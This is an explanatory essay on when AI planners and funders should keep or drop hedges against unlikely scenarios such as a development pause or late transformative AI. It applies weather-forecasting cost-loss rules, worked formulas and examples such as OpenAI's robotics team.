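# When to Drop a Hedge: Probability, Cost and Reversibility in AI Strategy

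## What is a hedge in AI strategy, and what does it mean to drop one?

AI strategy is the planning that governments, companies, charitable funders and researchers do for the arrival of far more capable artificial intelligence. Nobody knows when such AI will come, which technical methods will produce it, or whether governments will allow companies to build it. Planners therefore put most of their effort into the futures they consider likely, but they also hedge. A hedge is money, staff or attention that they give to a scenario they think unlikely, so that they do less badly if it happens. It uses up resources every year, and planners may never be able to rule the scenario out, so at some point they have to decide whether to drop the hedge.

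*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993), a guide for US Army planners, defines a hedging action as a step an organisation takes now to be better prepared if one of its important assumptions fails. In its example, the hosts of a picnic clear a space indoors and set up the barbecue under the eaves while it is still dry, which prepares them for rain but does not make it less likely. The guide uses a separate term, shaping actions, for steps meant to make an assumption hold or fail.

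Salting a road before a possible frost is a hedge. Thornes and Stephenson (2001), in *How to judge the quality and value of weather forecast products*, assumed for illustration that one night's salting costs a British local authority £20,000, and that a frost on unsalted roads costs it £160,000 in accidents and delays. Suppose the authority's engineer thinks there is a 30% chance of frost tonight. That 30% is a credence, the probability that a person or group assigns to a scenario occurring within the period the hedge covers.

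The engineer can compare salting with staying at home by working out the expected value of each, which is the average of its possible results weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines expected utility in the same way, with utility as a measure of how strongly one prefers an outcome. Leaving the roads alone has an expected loss of 30% of £160,000, or £48,000, while salting costs £20,000 whatever the weather. The lorries should therefore go out, even though the engineer expects a night without frost. At a credence of 5%, the expected loss would be only £8,000, and the lorries should stay in the depot. The break-even credence, at which the two choices have the same expected value, is somewhere between 5% and 30%.

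The £20,000 is the hedge's carrying cost for one night. Over a winter, that cost also includes the fleet, which in Manchester is nine gritting vehicles for 704 km of road, according to Manchester City Council's *Road gritting facts*. The right measure of the carrying cost is the best other use of the same money, people and attention. For a funder of AI research, that might be a grant for a project on a likelier scenario. Some of the cost may never appear in a budget. Dewar and colleagues describe a person who meets a wild animal and should stand still and look fierce. Backing away to get a head start in case of attack is a hedge, but it may provoke the attack.

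### The AI hedges in dispute

Safety research on AI other than language models is a hedge against the possibility that a substantially different technology overtakes today's leading systems. (Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn mainly from vast amounts of text.) Funders pay for this hedge with grants, and researchers spend years on it that they could have spent on the systems now in use.

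Preparation and advocacy for a pause cover the scenario in which a company, a state or a group of states deliberately halts or slows the development of the most advanced AI. Policy researchers, campaigners and their donors supply most of the work and money. The preparation includes designing ways for rival countries to verify that each has stopped. *Foundational beliefs (2026)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites these verification protocols as work that would be vital in some futures and irrelevant in others. In Dewar and colleagues' terms, designing the protocols is hedging and campaigning for a pause is shaping. The same organization often does both from one budget, but a campaign can change the probability of a pause, while an unused protocol mostly cannot.

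Some work is useful only if transformative AI is still many years away, so it serves as a hedge for that scenario. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world on a civilisational scale, for instance by doubling the rate of technological progress. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, gives the examples of founding a research field, completing a PhD, writing a book and climbing the ranks of a government. The people who do this work spend part of their careers on it, and funders pay for their salaries and training.

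Artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that matches people at most kinds of mental work) could arrive late, or it could come from a technology other than language models. These are separate scenarios, though people often confuse them. One popular argument holds that language models can never become AGI, and that AGI is therefore too distant to worry about. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a May 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that this conclusion doesn't follow even if the premise is true, because the timing depends largely on how much the new technology would have to differ from present methods. A slightly different technology could come quickly. Someone who doubts language models therefore has a reason to fund research on other kinds of AI, but needs a further reason to fund work that assumes AGI will arrive in the 2040s.

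Whether a piece of work counts as a hedge also depends on when someone expects transformative AI to arrive. Ord puts the chance of its arriving within five years at about one in five, so for him preparing for an early arrival is the hedge. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in early 2025 that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" would almost certainly exist by 2030. For anyone who agrees with Amodei, a ten-year training programme is the hedge and the crash programme is the main plan.

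### Four decisions that pass for one

When people say they have dropped a scenario, they can mean four different things. They may have come to believe that it is false. They may have ranked it below other scenarios, which then get money and attention first. They may have mothballed the hedge, which means cutting it to a small core so that it can be rebuilt quickly. Or they may have ended the hedge and let its people and knowledge go. Each of these decisions can be right when the next would be a mistake.

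The engineer with a 30% credence believes that there will be no frost, but still makes salting the first job of the evening, because priorities depend on what is at stake as well as on what is likely. A policy adviser could similarly expect no pause this decade but put verification ahead of work on more likely futures, reasoning that hardly anyone else is doing it and that a pause without it might collapse.

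Ranking a scenario low need not mean cutting its hedge, which still deserves full funding if the money would do less good anywhere else. A ranking also leaves out magnitudes, which often determine the right choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with two walkers deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Both would most like to be dry without an umbrella, then dry with one, then wet. The first walker values these outcomes at 10, 5 and 0, so taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4. The second values them at 8, 4 and 2, so taking it has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4. The first walker should therefore take an umbrella and the second should not, even though they rank the outcomes identically.

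Mothballing suits a hedge that will not be needed for a while but might be needed in a hurry. Manchester City Council sends its gritters out five hours before the forecast time of freezing, and a vehicle takes about four hours to treat its route. Five hours is enough when the lorries and salt are ready, so a council can leave the fleet parked all summer at little risk. If it sells the fleet, it will not be able to replace it in five hours. The equivalent in research is perhaps a handful of people who still know a subject well enough to teach it to newcomers. How small such a group can get before it stops working is an open question in most fields, and for AI safety it can't be worked out from a budget line.

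It can be right to drop a hedge even when the scenario it guards against is as likely as ever. A council can stop salting an old road once a bypass has taken its traffic, or once the county has taken over the salting, even if ice is as likely as before. In Wiblin's interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord applied the second reason to AI. He said governments and the AI safety community should make sure that somebody is working on each plausible arrival date, but an individual need not cover them all. A researcher need not think late arrival improbable to leave work on it for something more urgent, as long as others stay. But if all of them leave in the same year, each counting on the others to stay, nobody is left working on late arrival.

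### Two ways to get it wrong

One error is to maintain a hedge indefinitely for a scenario that no longer matters. This is easy to do because a year in which the scenario doesn't happen is only weak evidence against it. If a planner gives a scenario a 5% chance and it doesn't happen, that is what the planner expected, so the hedge survives its annual review. Meanwhile, the reason for the hedge may have disappeared. For example, a team preparing for a pause could keep improving inspections for a type of chip that data centres have retired. That work would be wasted even if the team was right that a pause was still possible.

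The opposite error is to drop a hedge merely because its scenario is less likely than a rival. Ord's *Broad Timelines* gives the example of a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. Because the experts also find it credible that the volcano will stay quiet, the mayor carries on as though it certainly will. Ord was thinking of government ministers who learn that the experts disagree about AI and take this as permission to plan for whichever date they like best. The mayor may well be right that the volcano won't erupt, but is wrong to treat an 80% chance as if it were 100%. If the risk stayed at 20% every year, a mayor who reasoned like this each January would have about a two-in-three chance of facing an eruption within five years.

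The story is persuasive partly because an evacuation plan is cheap and plainly works, which Ord does not mention. If the only proposal were a ruinously expensive wall that lava would flow over, the mayor should reject it, even though the chance of an eruption would still be 20%. AI hedges fall somewhere between the plan and the wall in cost and effectiveness, and much of the dispute about them is over where they fall.

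In the interview, Ord gave a harder version of the example, in which some experts expect an eruption within a year and others in ten years or more. A year is too short to build earthworks that would divert the lava, so the town needs an evacuation plan at once. It should also start on the earthworks, because if the eruption is a decade away, a town that has only made an evacuation plan will have wasted the time.

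When there are several scenarios, even the most likely one may be improbable. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, has published his probabilities for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental work. Ord calculates that they amount to 28% for the current US presidential term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. On these figures, a planner who prepared only for the next term, the most likely one, would have a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong period.

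This slip is easy to make, even for people who know about it. *Foundational beliefs* adopts a forecast from Kokotajlo that gives a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence by the end of 2029. It then treats many strategic questions as settled, given that AI will come soon, and lists a Trump administration governing the United States among the likely conditions. But that administration's term ends in January 2029, and the forecast implies at least a 50% chance that artificial general intelligence won't have arrived by then. The phrase "given short timelines" leaves out those later years. To its credit, the post also calls for a portfolio of strategies, because no single plan would work in every future.

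Which of the two errors is worse depends on the case. Thornes and Stephenson studied one site on the M62 motorway in the winter of 1995/96, when frost was possible on 77 nights and formed on 33. Salting on all 77 nights would have cost £1.54 million, including £880,000 on nights without frost. Never salting would have cost £5.28 million. The Met Office's forecasts missed four frosts and gave six false alarms, and a council that followed them would have spent £1.34 million. Too much caution was therefore much the cheaper mistake on that road, but this result depends on the estimated loss of £160,000 for each frosty night without salt. If the loss had been less than about £47,000, never salting would have been cheaper than always salting. Nobody has an estimate nearly as good for AI scenarios, and a general preference for caution or thrift cannot replace one.

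### What the decision depends on

Whether to keep a hedge depends on five quantities. Three of them, the probability, the carrying cost and the loss, appeared in the gritting example. The other two concern time.

- The probability of the scenario, within the period that the hedge covers.
- The carrying cost of staying prepared.
- The loss that preparation would avert. This is usually less than the whole loss, since an evacuation plan saves the townspeople and leaves their houses to the lava.
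- The speed at which people could rebuild a dropped preparation, compared with the warning they would get. Dewar and colleagues ask how soon an assumption may fail, how well planners can foresee the failure, and how long their response would take. Where good warning will come early enough, they let the action wait.
- The value of evidence still to come. If a result due next spring would show whether a scenario is worth worrying about, a few more months of upkeep may be a fair price for deciding afterwards. On the arrival date of transformative AI, Ord expects no such help: he thinks the uncertainty will probably last until the events are upon us, when only the bluntest responses remain.

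## At what probability does a hedge stop paying for itself?

The engineer in the gritting example should send the lorries out at a 30% chance of frost and keep them in at 5%. The threshold between the two depends on the ratio of what protection costs to the value at risk. The Swedish meteorologist Ångström was already describing users of forecasts by this ratio in papers of 1919 and 1922, according to Liljas and Murphy (1994) in *Anders Ångström and his early papers on probability forecasting*. Thompson and Brier made the ratio into a decision rule in 1955, and Carter (1972) gives the rule in its usual form in *Weather Forecasts, Users' Economic Expenses and Decision Strategies*. If protecting on one occasion costs C, and bad weather causes a loss of L when nobody has protected, the rule is to protect when the probability of bad weather is above C/L and not to protect when it is below. If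 the probability equals C/L, either choice will do.

### The cost-loss rule

Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* derives the threshold for users of European weather forecasts. On nights when the chance of frost is p, salting always costs C. Not salting costs L if frost forms and nothing otherwise, so it costs pL on average. Salting is therefore cheaper when C is less than pL, or equivalently when p is greater than C/L. With a cost of £20,000 and a loss of £160,000, the engineer should salt at any chance above 12.5%.

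The £160,000 loss is a rough figure. Thornes (2002), in *The Quality and Value of Road Weather Forecasts*, explains that he had earlier found the benefits of winter road maintenance to be about eight times its cost, and the loss in the example is eight times £20,000. This doesn't affect the decision, because the break-even probability depends only on the ratio of cost to loss. A council with ten times the roads, costs and losses would have the same break-even probability.

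The ratio belongs to the person deciding, and two people who trust the same forecast can rightly act on it differently. Richardson collected the few ratios that researchers had estimated for real decisions:

| Decision | Probability above which protection pays |
|---|---|
| Drying raisins | 3% |
| Protecting orchards | 2–5% |
| Loading fuel on aircraft | 1–12% |
| Gritting roads in winter | 12.5% |

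Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, treats one in ten as a typical threshold for acting on weather warnings. Growers and airlines routinely pay to protect themselves against events they expect not to happen, so a 5% chance alone doesn't make a scenario too unlikely to plan for. However, these figures don't set a standard for AI, because they come from trades that face the same decision repeatedly and can count the damage afterwards.

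A run of false alarms is a poor reason to drop a hedge unless it changes the probability of the threat. In *The boy who cried wolf*, Roulston and Smith retell the fable as a cost-loss problem, in which each run up the hill has a cost C and staying at home when the wolf comes brings a loss L. They suggest that the boy's mistake may have been to overestimate how rational the villagers were. After two or three wasted runs, the villagers should have trusted his cries less. But L is much larger than C, so they should have stayed at home only once the probability of a wolf, given a cry, had fallen below the small ratio C/L.

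### What the hedge prevents, and what it brings anyway

The simple rule assumes that protection removes the whole loss. Few AI hedges would do that, so L has to give way to A, the part of the loss that the hedge would avert. Keeping the hedge then costs C for certain, plus the remaining loss L − A if the scenario happens, for an expected total of C + p(L − A). Dropping it costs pL. The hedge is worth keeping when pA is greater than C, and the break-even credence is

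p* = C/A.

Richardson reaches the same result from a table with a separate cost for each of the four combinations of action and weather. His threshold is the cost of acting divided by the part of the loss that acting can prevent.

If a hedge has a carrying cost of 1 and would avert a loss of 20 in the same units, the break-even credence is 1/20, or 5%. At a credence of 10% the hedge saves 2 on average for a cost of 1, and at 2% it saves only 0.4. The scenario's total loss may be larger, say 100, with the hedge preventing only a fifth of it. A planner who divides by 100 instead of 20 will get a break-even credence of 1% and keep the hedge at credences between 1% and 5%, where it costs more than it saves on average. This mistake is easy to make about AI because descriptions of a disaster are usually much more vivid than accounts of how a particular preparation would reduce it.

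Some preparation also brings a benefit in every scenario. *Foundational beliefs* gives the example of transparency requirements for AI companies, which would help in many different futures. If B is the benefit that arrives whatever happens, keeping the hedge pays when pA + B is greater than C, so

p* = (C − B)/A.

In the example, a benefit of 0.5 halves the break-even credence to 2.5%. If B is as large as C, the work is justified however unlikely the scenario is. People who run a hedge have a motive to find such benefits, so B deserves more suspicion than the other terms. A team that designs chip inspections for a pause and claims that its work also helps enforce export controls should be able to name an official who would use it.

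### When the money's other use also fights a catastrophe

Defenders of an AI hedge often point to the size of the catastrophe it guards against. Jones (2025) examines how far that argument goes when the alternative is ordinary spending, in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* He estimates that people would pay $100,000 each, more than a year's GDP per head, to avoid a 1% risk of death. If the risk fell within the next two decades, that could justify spending 5% of GDP a year to reduce it, depending on how well the spending worked. Most versions of his model justify spending at least 1% of GDP, even if future generations are given no weight.

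*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives a larger figure. It considers a benevolent planner who faces a p(doom) (the probability that AI destroys humanity) of about 1%, near the bottom of the range of AI experts' estimates. The planner would give up at least 10% of the world's consumption every year to eliminate that risk. This slightly overstates the case for the spending, because it assumes that the money would remove the risk completely.

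In both calculations, the money would otherwise go on consumption. A funder of AI safety is in a different position, because the next-best grant usually fights a catastrophe too. Suppose one more grant would lower the chance of catastrophe by h if the unlikely scenario happens, and the same grant spent on the main plan would lower it by m if the likely scenario happens. Call the probabilities of the two scenarios p and q, and let V be the loss from a catastrophe in either. The hedge is then worth p × h × V and the main plan q × m × V. V appears on both sides and cancels, so the hedge wins only if

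h/m > q/p.

If q is 80% and p is 5%, the hedge has to be at least 16 times as effective in its own scenario as the main plan is in the likely one. This threshold stays the same if the funder decides that a catastrophe would be a thousand times worse than she had thought, because both grants become a thousand times more valuable. Likewise, if every outcome in the running example is ten times as grave, C rises from 1 to 10 and A from 20 to 200, so the break-even credence stays at 5%.

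"The stakes are enormous" is therefore a good argument for moving money from yachts to AI safety, but a very weak one for moving it between two AI safety projects. *The overall cost-effectiveness of an intervention often matters less than the counterfactual* argues that people who advise donors should take credit only for the difference between what the donor does and what the donor would have done otherwise. A campaigner who raises a million pounds for a pause from someone who would have bought a yacht has a strong case even if a pause is very unlikely. If the million would have gone to another safety project, the campaigner needs to show that a pause is likely enough, and the campaign effective enough, to beat that project.

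The cancellation is complete only if a catastrophe would be equally bad in both scenarios. If it would be twice as bad in the unlikely one, the hedge needs to be only 8 times as effective. A claim that it would be millions of times worse is closer to what *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* calls "reckless appeals to astronomical stakes". Tiny probabilities of vast losses also raise separate difficulties.

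Tomasik (2015), in *Why charities don't differ astronomically in cost-effectiveness*, suspects that charities within one field differ in expected effectiveness by less than a factor of about 5. This doesn't rule out a hedge that is 16 times as effective in the one scenario where it matters, because expected effectiveness already accounts for the chance that the work proves useless. Tomasik's figure is an informed guess, but if it is roughly right, a funder who chooses wrongly between a hedge and the main plan will usually lose much less than talk of astronomical stakes suggests.

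The most concrete reason to expect a large factor is that hardly anyone has worked on the unlikely scenario, so its best projects are still unfunded. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Variation in cost effectiveness* points out that extra donations to a charity tend to do less good as its funding grows. Donors who choose charities by cost-effectiveness will therefore tend to make them more equally cost-effective.

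### How much to give an unlikely scenario

When spending has diminishing returns, a funder can ask how large a hedge should be as well as whether to have one. Suppose she has a budget of X = 100 to divide between two equally serious scenarios, an unlikely one with probability p and another with probability 1 − p. The best split depends heavily on the shape of the returns curve.

A common assumption is that spending x on a scenario brings a benefit of ln(x) if the scenario happens, so each doubling of the money adds the same amount. A funder with £100 who spends £x on an unlikely scenario with probability p, and the rest on the main plan, wants to maximise p ln(x) + (1 − p) ln(100 − x). At the best split, one more pound adds the same expected benefit to either side. That benefit is p/x for the hedge and (1 − p)/(100 − x) for the main plan, and these are equal when x = 100p. A scenario with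 a 5% chance therefore gets 5% of the money, and one with a 0.1% chance gets 0.1%.

If returns are logarithmic, every scenario gets some money, however unlikely it is, because the logarithm falls without limit near zero, which makes the first penny infinitely valuable. No real research field has returns like that. Anyone who recommends dividing a budget in proportion to credences is assuming a curve of this kind and should be prepared to defend it.

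A more realistic curve is ln(1 + x/a), which starts from zero when nobody has spent anything. The constant a is the amount of spending at which an extra pound does half as much good as the first pound did. The first pound on the hedge is worth p/a. If the main plan has the whole budget, its last pound is worth (1 − p)/(a + X). The hedge should get nothing unless its first pound beats the main plan's last one, and the two are equal at

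p* = a/(2a + X).

If X is 100 and a is 10, the break-even credence is 10/120, or 8.3%. If a is 1, it is 1/102, or about 1%. Above the break-even credence, the hedge should get p(2a + X) − a. The table shows this amount for a budget of 100.

| Credence in the unlikely scenario | Returns of ln(x) | Returns of ln(1 + x/a), a = 1 | Returns of ln(1 + x/a), a = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | 1.0 | 0 |
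| 5% | 5 | 4.1 | 0 |
| 10% | 10 | 9.2 | 2 |
| 20% | 20 | 19.4 | 14 |

Two funders who both give the unlikely scenario a 5% probability could thus disagree about whether to fund the hedge at all. One thinks mainstream safety work runs out of good projects quickly (a low a) and gives the scenario 4% of her budget. The other thinks mainstream work could absorb much more money before its quality dropped, and gives the scenario nothing. They would do better to check how good the last few grants under the main plan were, since more forecasting would not settle their disagreement.

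The break-even credence also depends on the size of the budget, X. If X rises from 100 to 1,000 and a stays at 10, the credence falls from 8.3% to about 1%, because a field with more money gets to its weaker projects sooner. A commenter on *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, a post about effective altruism (EA), wishes the movement were bigger so that it could hedge more, which fits this result.

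A single donor should take into account the money that everyone has already put in. Suppose the credence is 10% and a = 10, so the hedge's share in the table is 2 out of 100. If another foundation is already spending 10 on the hedge and the field's other 90 goes to the main plan, the next pound is worth 0.005 on the hedge and 0.009 on the main plan. A small donor should then not add to the hedge, even though it is still worth having. If that foundation withdraws and its money moves to the main plan, the same donor should fund the hedge, because the first pound there is worth 0.01 and the next pound on the main plan is worth about 0.008.

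Diminishing returns also limit how much protection is worth buying. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies a result that Gordon and Loeb proved for information security in 2002. Under broad assumptions about how spending reduces the chance of a breach, the best level of spending is never more than about 37% of the expected loss, and often far less. This is a useful check on large programmes, but it doesn't apply to every hedge. At a 30% chance of frost, salting costs the engineer 42% of the expected loss of £48,000 and is still clearly right, because the engineer can't buy part of a night's salting, and the full night's salting removes the whole loss.

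### Trimming a hedge and ending it

A hedge can be too large and still be worth keeping. Its right size depends on what the last pound spent on it achieves, while whether to end it depends on how much the whole hedge achieves compared with the best alternative use of all its money.

In the example with a = 1 and a credence of 5%, the answer depends on whether the hedge can be trimmed. The best size for it is about 4 out of 100. If it now costs 10, the last 6 would do more good on the main plan, so the funder should trim the hedge to 4 if she can. But suppose the hedge is a laboratory that can't run on less than 10. Keeping it adds 0.05 × ln(11), or 0.12, in expected benefit, while taking 10 away from the main plan loses 0.95 × ln(101/91), or 0.10. She should keep the whole laboratory even though it is more than twice the size she would like. If the smallest laboratory that works costs more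 than about 13, she should close it.

A funder who wants to cut spending on a hedge needs to know the smallest size at which it still works. Many organisations handle a bad year by cutting every programme by the same percentage, which can leave a hedge just below that size, where it costs nearly as much as before but no longer protects against anything.

### Attention and plans that clash

Maintaining an AI hedge takes attention as well as money. The director of a ten-person organisation can properly follow perhaps two or three subjects a month, and if a hedge takes up one of them, the time she spends on it may be worth more than the salaries. If the money comes to 1 and the lost attention is worth another 1, the break-even credence in the running example doubles from 5% to 10%.

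Testing hedges one at a time is also misleading, because they compete for attention. Imagine five hedges that each cost 1, avert a loss of 20 and have a 6% chance of mattering. Each passes the test by itself, but only narrowly, with an expected saving of 1.2 against a cost of 1. The fifth takes attention from the other four as well as from the main plan, so its true cost is higher than the first one's. A sensible director might therefore keep only three of the five without thinking the other two scenarios any less likely.

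Some hedges damage the main plan. If an organisation advises ministers to prepare for transformative AI within three years and also asks them to fund a twenty-year training programme, the ministers may take neither request seriously. An organisation that campaigns against AI companies may lose access to the models its researchers need. In the formula, this damage is a negative B. If a hedge costs 1 and does the main plan 1 unit of harm whatever happens, the break-even credence is again 10%. Sometimes the solution is to have another organisation take on the hedge, because one that makes opposite bets will have trouble explaining what it believes to the people it advises.

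### One decision, fear of large losses, and unknown stakes

The cost-loss rule can apply to a one-off event such as the arrival of transformative AI. Carter presents it as a way to minimise expense over a long run of similar decisions, but the derivation doesn't need repetition. The quantity pL can be the expected value of a single choice, and Richardson obtains the same kind of threshold using utilities instead of average costs.

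A single decision does remove the chance to check the probabilities. Richardson's rule is for reliable forecasts, where events forecast at 5% happen about one time in twenty. He notes that users can correct unreliable forecasts by relabelling them from past results, but there are no past results for the arrival of transformative AI. Small errors in the credence do little harm. If the planner in the running example drops the hedge because she thinks the probability is 4%, and it is really 6%, she is 0.2 worse off on average. If it is really 20%, she is 3 worse off. She should worry more about whether she could be wrong by a factor of five than about the difference between 4% and 6%.

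The rule also assumes that a loss of 20 is twenty times as bad as a loss of 1. If the larger loss would ruin someone, it is worse than that, and their threshold should be lower. Richardson shows that if no loss has a utility of 1 and the worst loss has a utility of 0, the threshold is 1 minus the utility of paying for protection. If a loss of 20 is forty times as bad as a loss of 1, paying 1 has a utility of 39/40, and the threshold is 2.5% instead of 5%.

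Such caution raises the average expense. Carter tested it on five-hour forecasts of cloud height at Seattle airport in the winter of 1965–66, using estimated costs for landings and take-offs. Decisions that minimised the average expense cost 10.3% of the losses at stake, while a more cautious strategy, suited to an operator with little capital, cost 11.2%. Stephenson finds a similar trade-off in a simulated month of warnings about a hazard that strikes on one day in thirty. To minimise the average loss, the forecaster should give a false alarm on 8% of the harmless days. To reduce losses in the worst months, the forecaster should do so on 23%, and the gap widens as the hazard becomes rarer.

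Fear of an AI catastrophe is a reason to hedge at lower probabilities than the simple rule allows if the hedge's money would otherwise go on something safe, but not if it would otherwise fund another way of preventing the same catastrophe. In the second case, moving money to the hedge reduces the danger in one scenario and raises it in another. When the only outcomes are catastrophe and no catastrophe, anyone who maximises expected utility will choose whatever makes catastrophe least likely overall, however much they fear it.

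The hardest objection to answer is that nobody knows the losses. When Thornes and Stephenson applied the rule to road salting, one condition they listed was that the user knows the precise probability and the costs and losses in money. AI strategists know none of these. Richardson's version with utilities helps a little because it requires only preferences. A funder can consider how likely the scenario would have to be for her to be indifferent between paying for the hedge and taking the risk. But her answer may not be much use if she has never thought through what the hedge would prevent.

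*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses a different method to decide how much computing power should go to safety research when nobody knows how productive that research is. It considers a baseline, nine variations that each change one assumption, and three that combine several unfavourable changes. It then chooses the commitment whose largest regret across these cases is smallest, where regret is how much worse a choice does than the best choice under the same assumptions.

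Without probabilities, this method favours keeping far too many hedges. In the running example, keeping the hedge can cause a regret of at most 1, if the scenario never happens, while dropping it can cause a regret of 19. The method would favour keeping every hedge that averts a loss of more than twice its cost, even against scenarios that nobody believes in, and no budget could pay for them all.

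The method works better if the planner keeps her credence and applies the method only to the loss averted, A. Suppose she thinks that A could be anywhere between 5 and 40, with C set at 1. At a credence p, keeping the hedge loses at most 1 − 5p on average compared with dropping it, and dropping it loses at most 40p − 1 compared with keeping it. The two are equal at a credence of 4.4%, which is C divided by the midpoint of her range. If she raises the top of the range from 40 to 100, the break-even credence drops to 1.9%. She therefore has to defend the top of the range as carefully as her credence, because a high enough guess there can justify keeping almost any hedge.

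## How much does it matter how fast a dropped hedge could be rebuilt?

The break-even credence C/A is calculated as if a dropped hedge could never be rebuilt. If the scenario happens, the planner loses all of A, however much warning she had. In practice, planners can often rebuild a hedge before they need it. For example, a council that sells its gritters in April has until the first frost to replace them.

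Whether that second chance helps depends on two lengths of time. The warning time, W, runs from the first clear sign of the scenario to the moment the planner needs to be prepared. The rebuild time, R, is how long she would need to get the dropped hedge working again.

### Adding time to the rule

Let u be the probability that W is shorter than R, so that a rebuilt hedge would come too late. Rebuilding also has a one-off restart cost, K, which covers recruitment and training as well as equipment. If the planner drops the hedge and the scenario never happens, she loses nothing. If it does happen, she loses A when the warning is too short and pays K when it is long enough. Dropping the hedge therefore costs her, on average,

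p[uA + (1 − u)K].

Keeping it costs C, and the two are equal at

p* = C/(uA + (1 − u)K).

In the running example C is 1 and A is 20. If restarting costs 2, the break-even credence depends on u as follows.

| Chance that the warning is too short (u) | Average cost of having dropped the hedge, if the scenario happens | Break-even credence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9% |
| 0.25 | 6.5 | 15% |
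| 0 | 2 | 50% |

The top row is the old rule. In the bottom row the planner can always rebuild in time, so she chooses between paying 1 now and paying 2 later if the need arises, and she should drop the hedge at any credence below one half. Two people who agree on how likely a scenario is, what the hedge costs and how much harm it would avert can still set thresholds ten times apart because they disagree about u.

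The formula is slightly optimistic because it assumes that the planner spends K only when there is time for the rebuild to work. If she can't tell, she will restart anyway and spend K in both cases, which lowers the 15% to 14%. A half-finished rebuild may avert part of the loss, which would raise the figure. Neither correction matters as much as getting u roughly right.

It is tempting to estimate u by comparing an average warning with an average rebuild, but this can go badly wrong. Suppose that warnings last a year on average, and that a warning is as likely to run out in its tenth month as in its first. Lengths of time with this property follow an exponential distribution, and the chance that a warning is still running after R years is e^(−R). The chance that it has already run out is

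u = 1 − e^(−R).

If a rebuild takes six months, the probability u that it comes too late is 0.39, and the break-even credence is 11%. If it takes two years, u is 0.86 and the break-even credence is 5.7%. Even a six-month rebuild is often too late when the average warning is a year, because many warnings are much shorter than the average.

If every warning lasted exactly a year, the six-month rebuild would never be late, and the break-even credence would be 50%. Doubling the average warning to two years, while leaving it as erratic as before, would raise the break-even credence only from 11% to 17%. A planner therefore gains a lot from any guaranteed minimum warning, such as a mandatory one-year delay between a law passing and taking effect.

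A warning is also useless until somebody notices it. The people best able to recognise the first sign of an obscure scenario are often those who worked on the hedge, so dropping it can leave less time to respond as well as making the rebuild slower. Keeping one person who still reads the relevant papers may be more useful than keeping the equipment.

### When the alarm is false

Some alarms will send the planner off to rebuild a hedge that she then doesn't need. If f is the number of false restarts she expects during the period, dropping the hedge costs an extra fK, and the break-even credence becomes

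p* = (C − fK)/(uA + (1 − u)K).

With u at 0.25, a one-in-ten chance of a false restart lowers it from 15% to 12%. If she expects a false restart every other period, it falls to zero, because the restarts alone cost as much as keeping the hedge.

That last result holds only for someone who responds to every alarm. Whether to respond is itself a cost-loss decision, in which K is the cost of protection and the protection works only if there is time to rebuild. She should restart the hedge when the probability of the scenario, given the alarm, is above K/[(1 − u)A], which is 13% in this case. If the probability is only 8% after an alarm, she should investigate further but not start recruiting.

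A planner who acts on fainter signs can start rebuilding sooner, but she will have more false restarts. Suppose that waiting for official announcements gives her a u of 0.5 and no false restarts, and that acting on rumours would cut u to 0.25. If rumours cause 0.1 false restarts per period, the break-even credence rises from 9% to 12%, so acting on them makes it safer to drop the hedge. If they cause 0.25, the break-even credence falls to 8%, and she would do better to wait for the announcements.

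### What decays and what keeps

A team that closes can easily preserve its documents and code, but most of its knowledge leaves with its members. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), has published a draft treaty for a halt and a longer draft international agreement. Both would remain available if MIRI closed. But MIRI (2025) reported that its chief executive, president and governance researchers had handled most of its dealings with policymakers themselves. If they left, a newcomer could read the drafts in a week but might need years to become someone a senator's adviser would think to call, and could lose that contact if the senator lost an election.

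Tacit skill, meaning what people can do but haven't written down, is just as hard to store. In research it includes knowing which approaches failed and why. MIRI kept much of its research private for years because it feared that publishing would speed up dangerous AI. A MIRI employee, giving a personal view, says that its theoretical team published widely and that many of the team's ideas have become basic to how others discuss the subject. The same employee says that an ambitious push in 2020 and 2021 resulted in essentially nothing. That push might have left little even if its members had published everything. Still, a written record of failures saves the next team from repeating them, so a planner about to end a hedge can lower K by paying its staff for a few more months to write up what they know.

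### OpenAI's robotics group

There are few well-documented cases of an AI organisation dropping a line of research and later returning to it. One is OpenAI's work on robotics. By October 2019, its robotics group had trained a robotic hand that could unscramble a Rubik's Cube between 20% and 60% of the time. In a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team*, the company said it had decided in October 2020 to stop robotics research and move the team to other projects. The public learned of the decision only in July 2021, after co-founder Wojciech Zaremba mentioned it on a podcast.

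Zaremba's main reason was a lack of data. The group had hoped to go far with data generated by its own systems and with reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and reward. He had since come to think that pretraining, which means training a model first on a large stock of existing data, made models more intelligent a hundred times more cheaply. He still believed in the group's approach and thought a robotics company would have continued with it. In the rule's terms, C had risen because the same people could now do more for OpenAI's main goal elsewhere.

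In late May 2024 Forbes reported, in a passage that OODA Loop reproduces, that OpenAI had started a new robotics group about two months earlier and was hiring some of its first members. OpenAI confirmed the report, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI relaunches robotics unit four years after shutting it down* (2024), which adds that several members of the old group still worked at the company and could make the return easier. A dropped hedge is also easier to rebuild when other people have kept working on the subject, as they had in robotics. OpenAI's start-up fund had invested in companies building humanoid robots, and OpenAI later hired a Stanford researcher who had worked on tests for household robots, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is quietly rebuilding its robotics team* reports.

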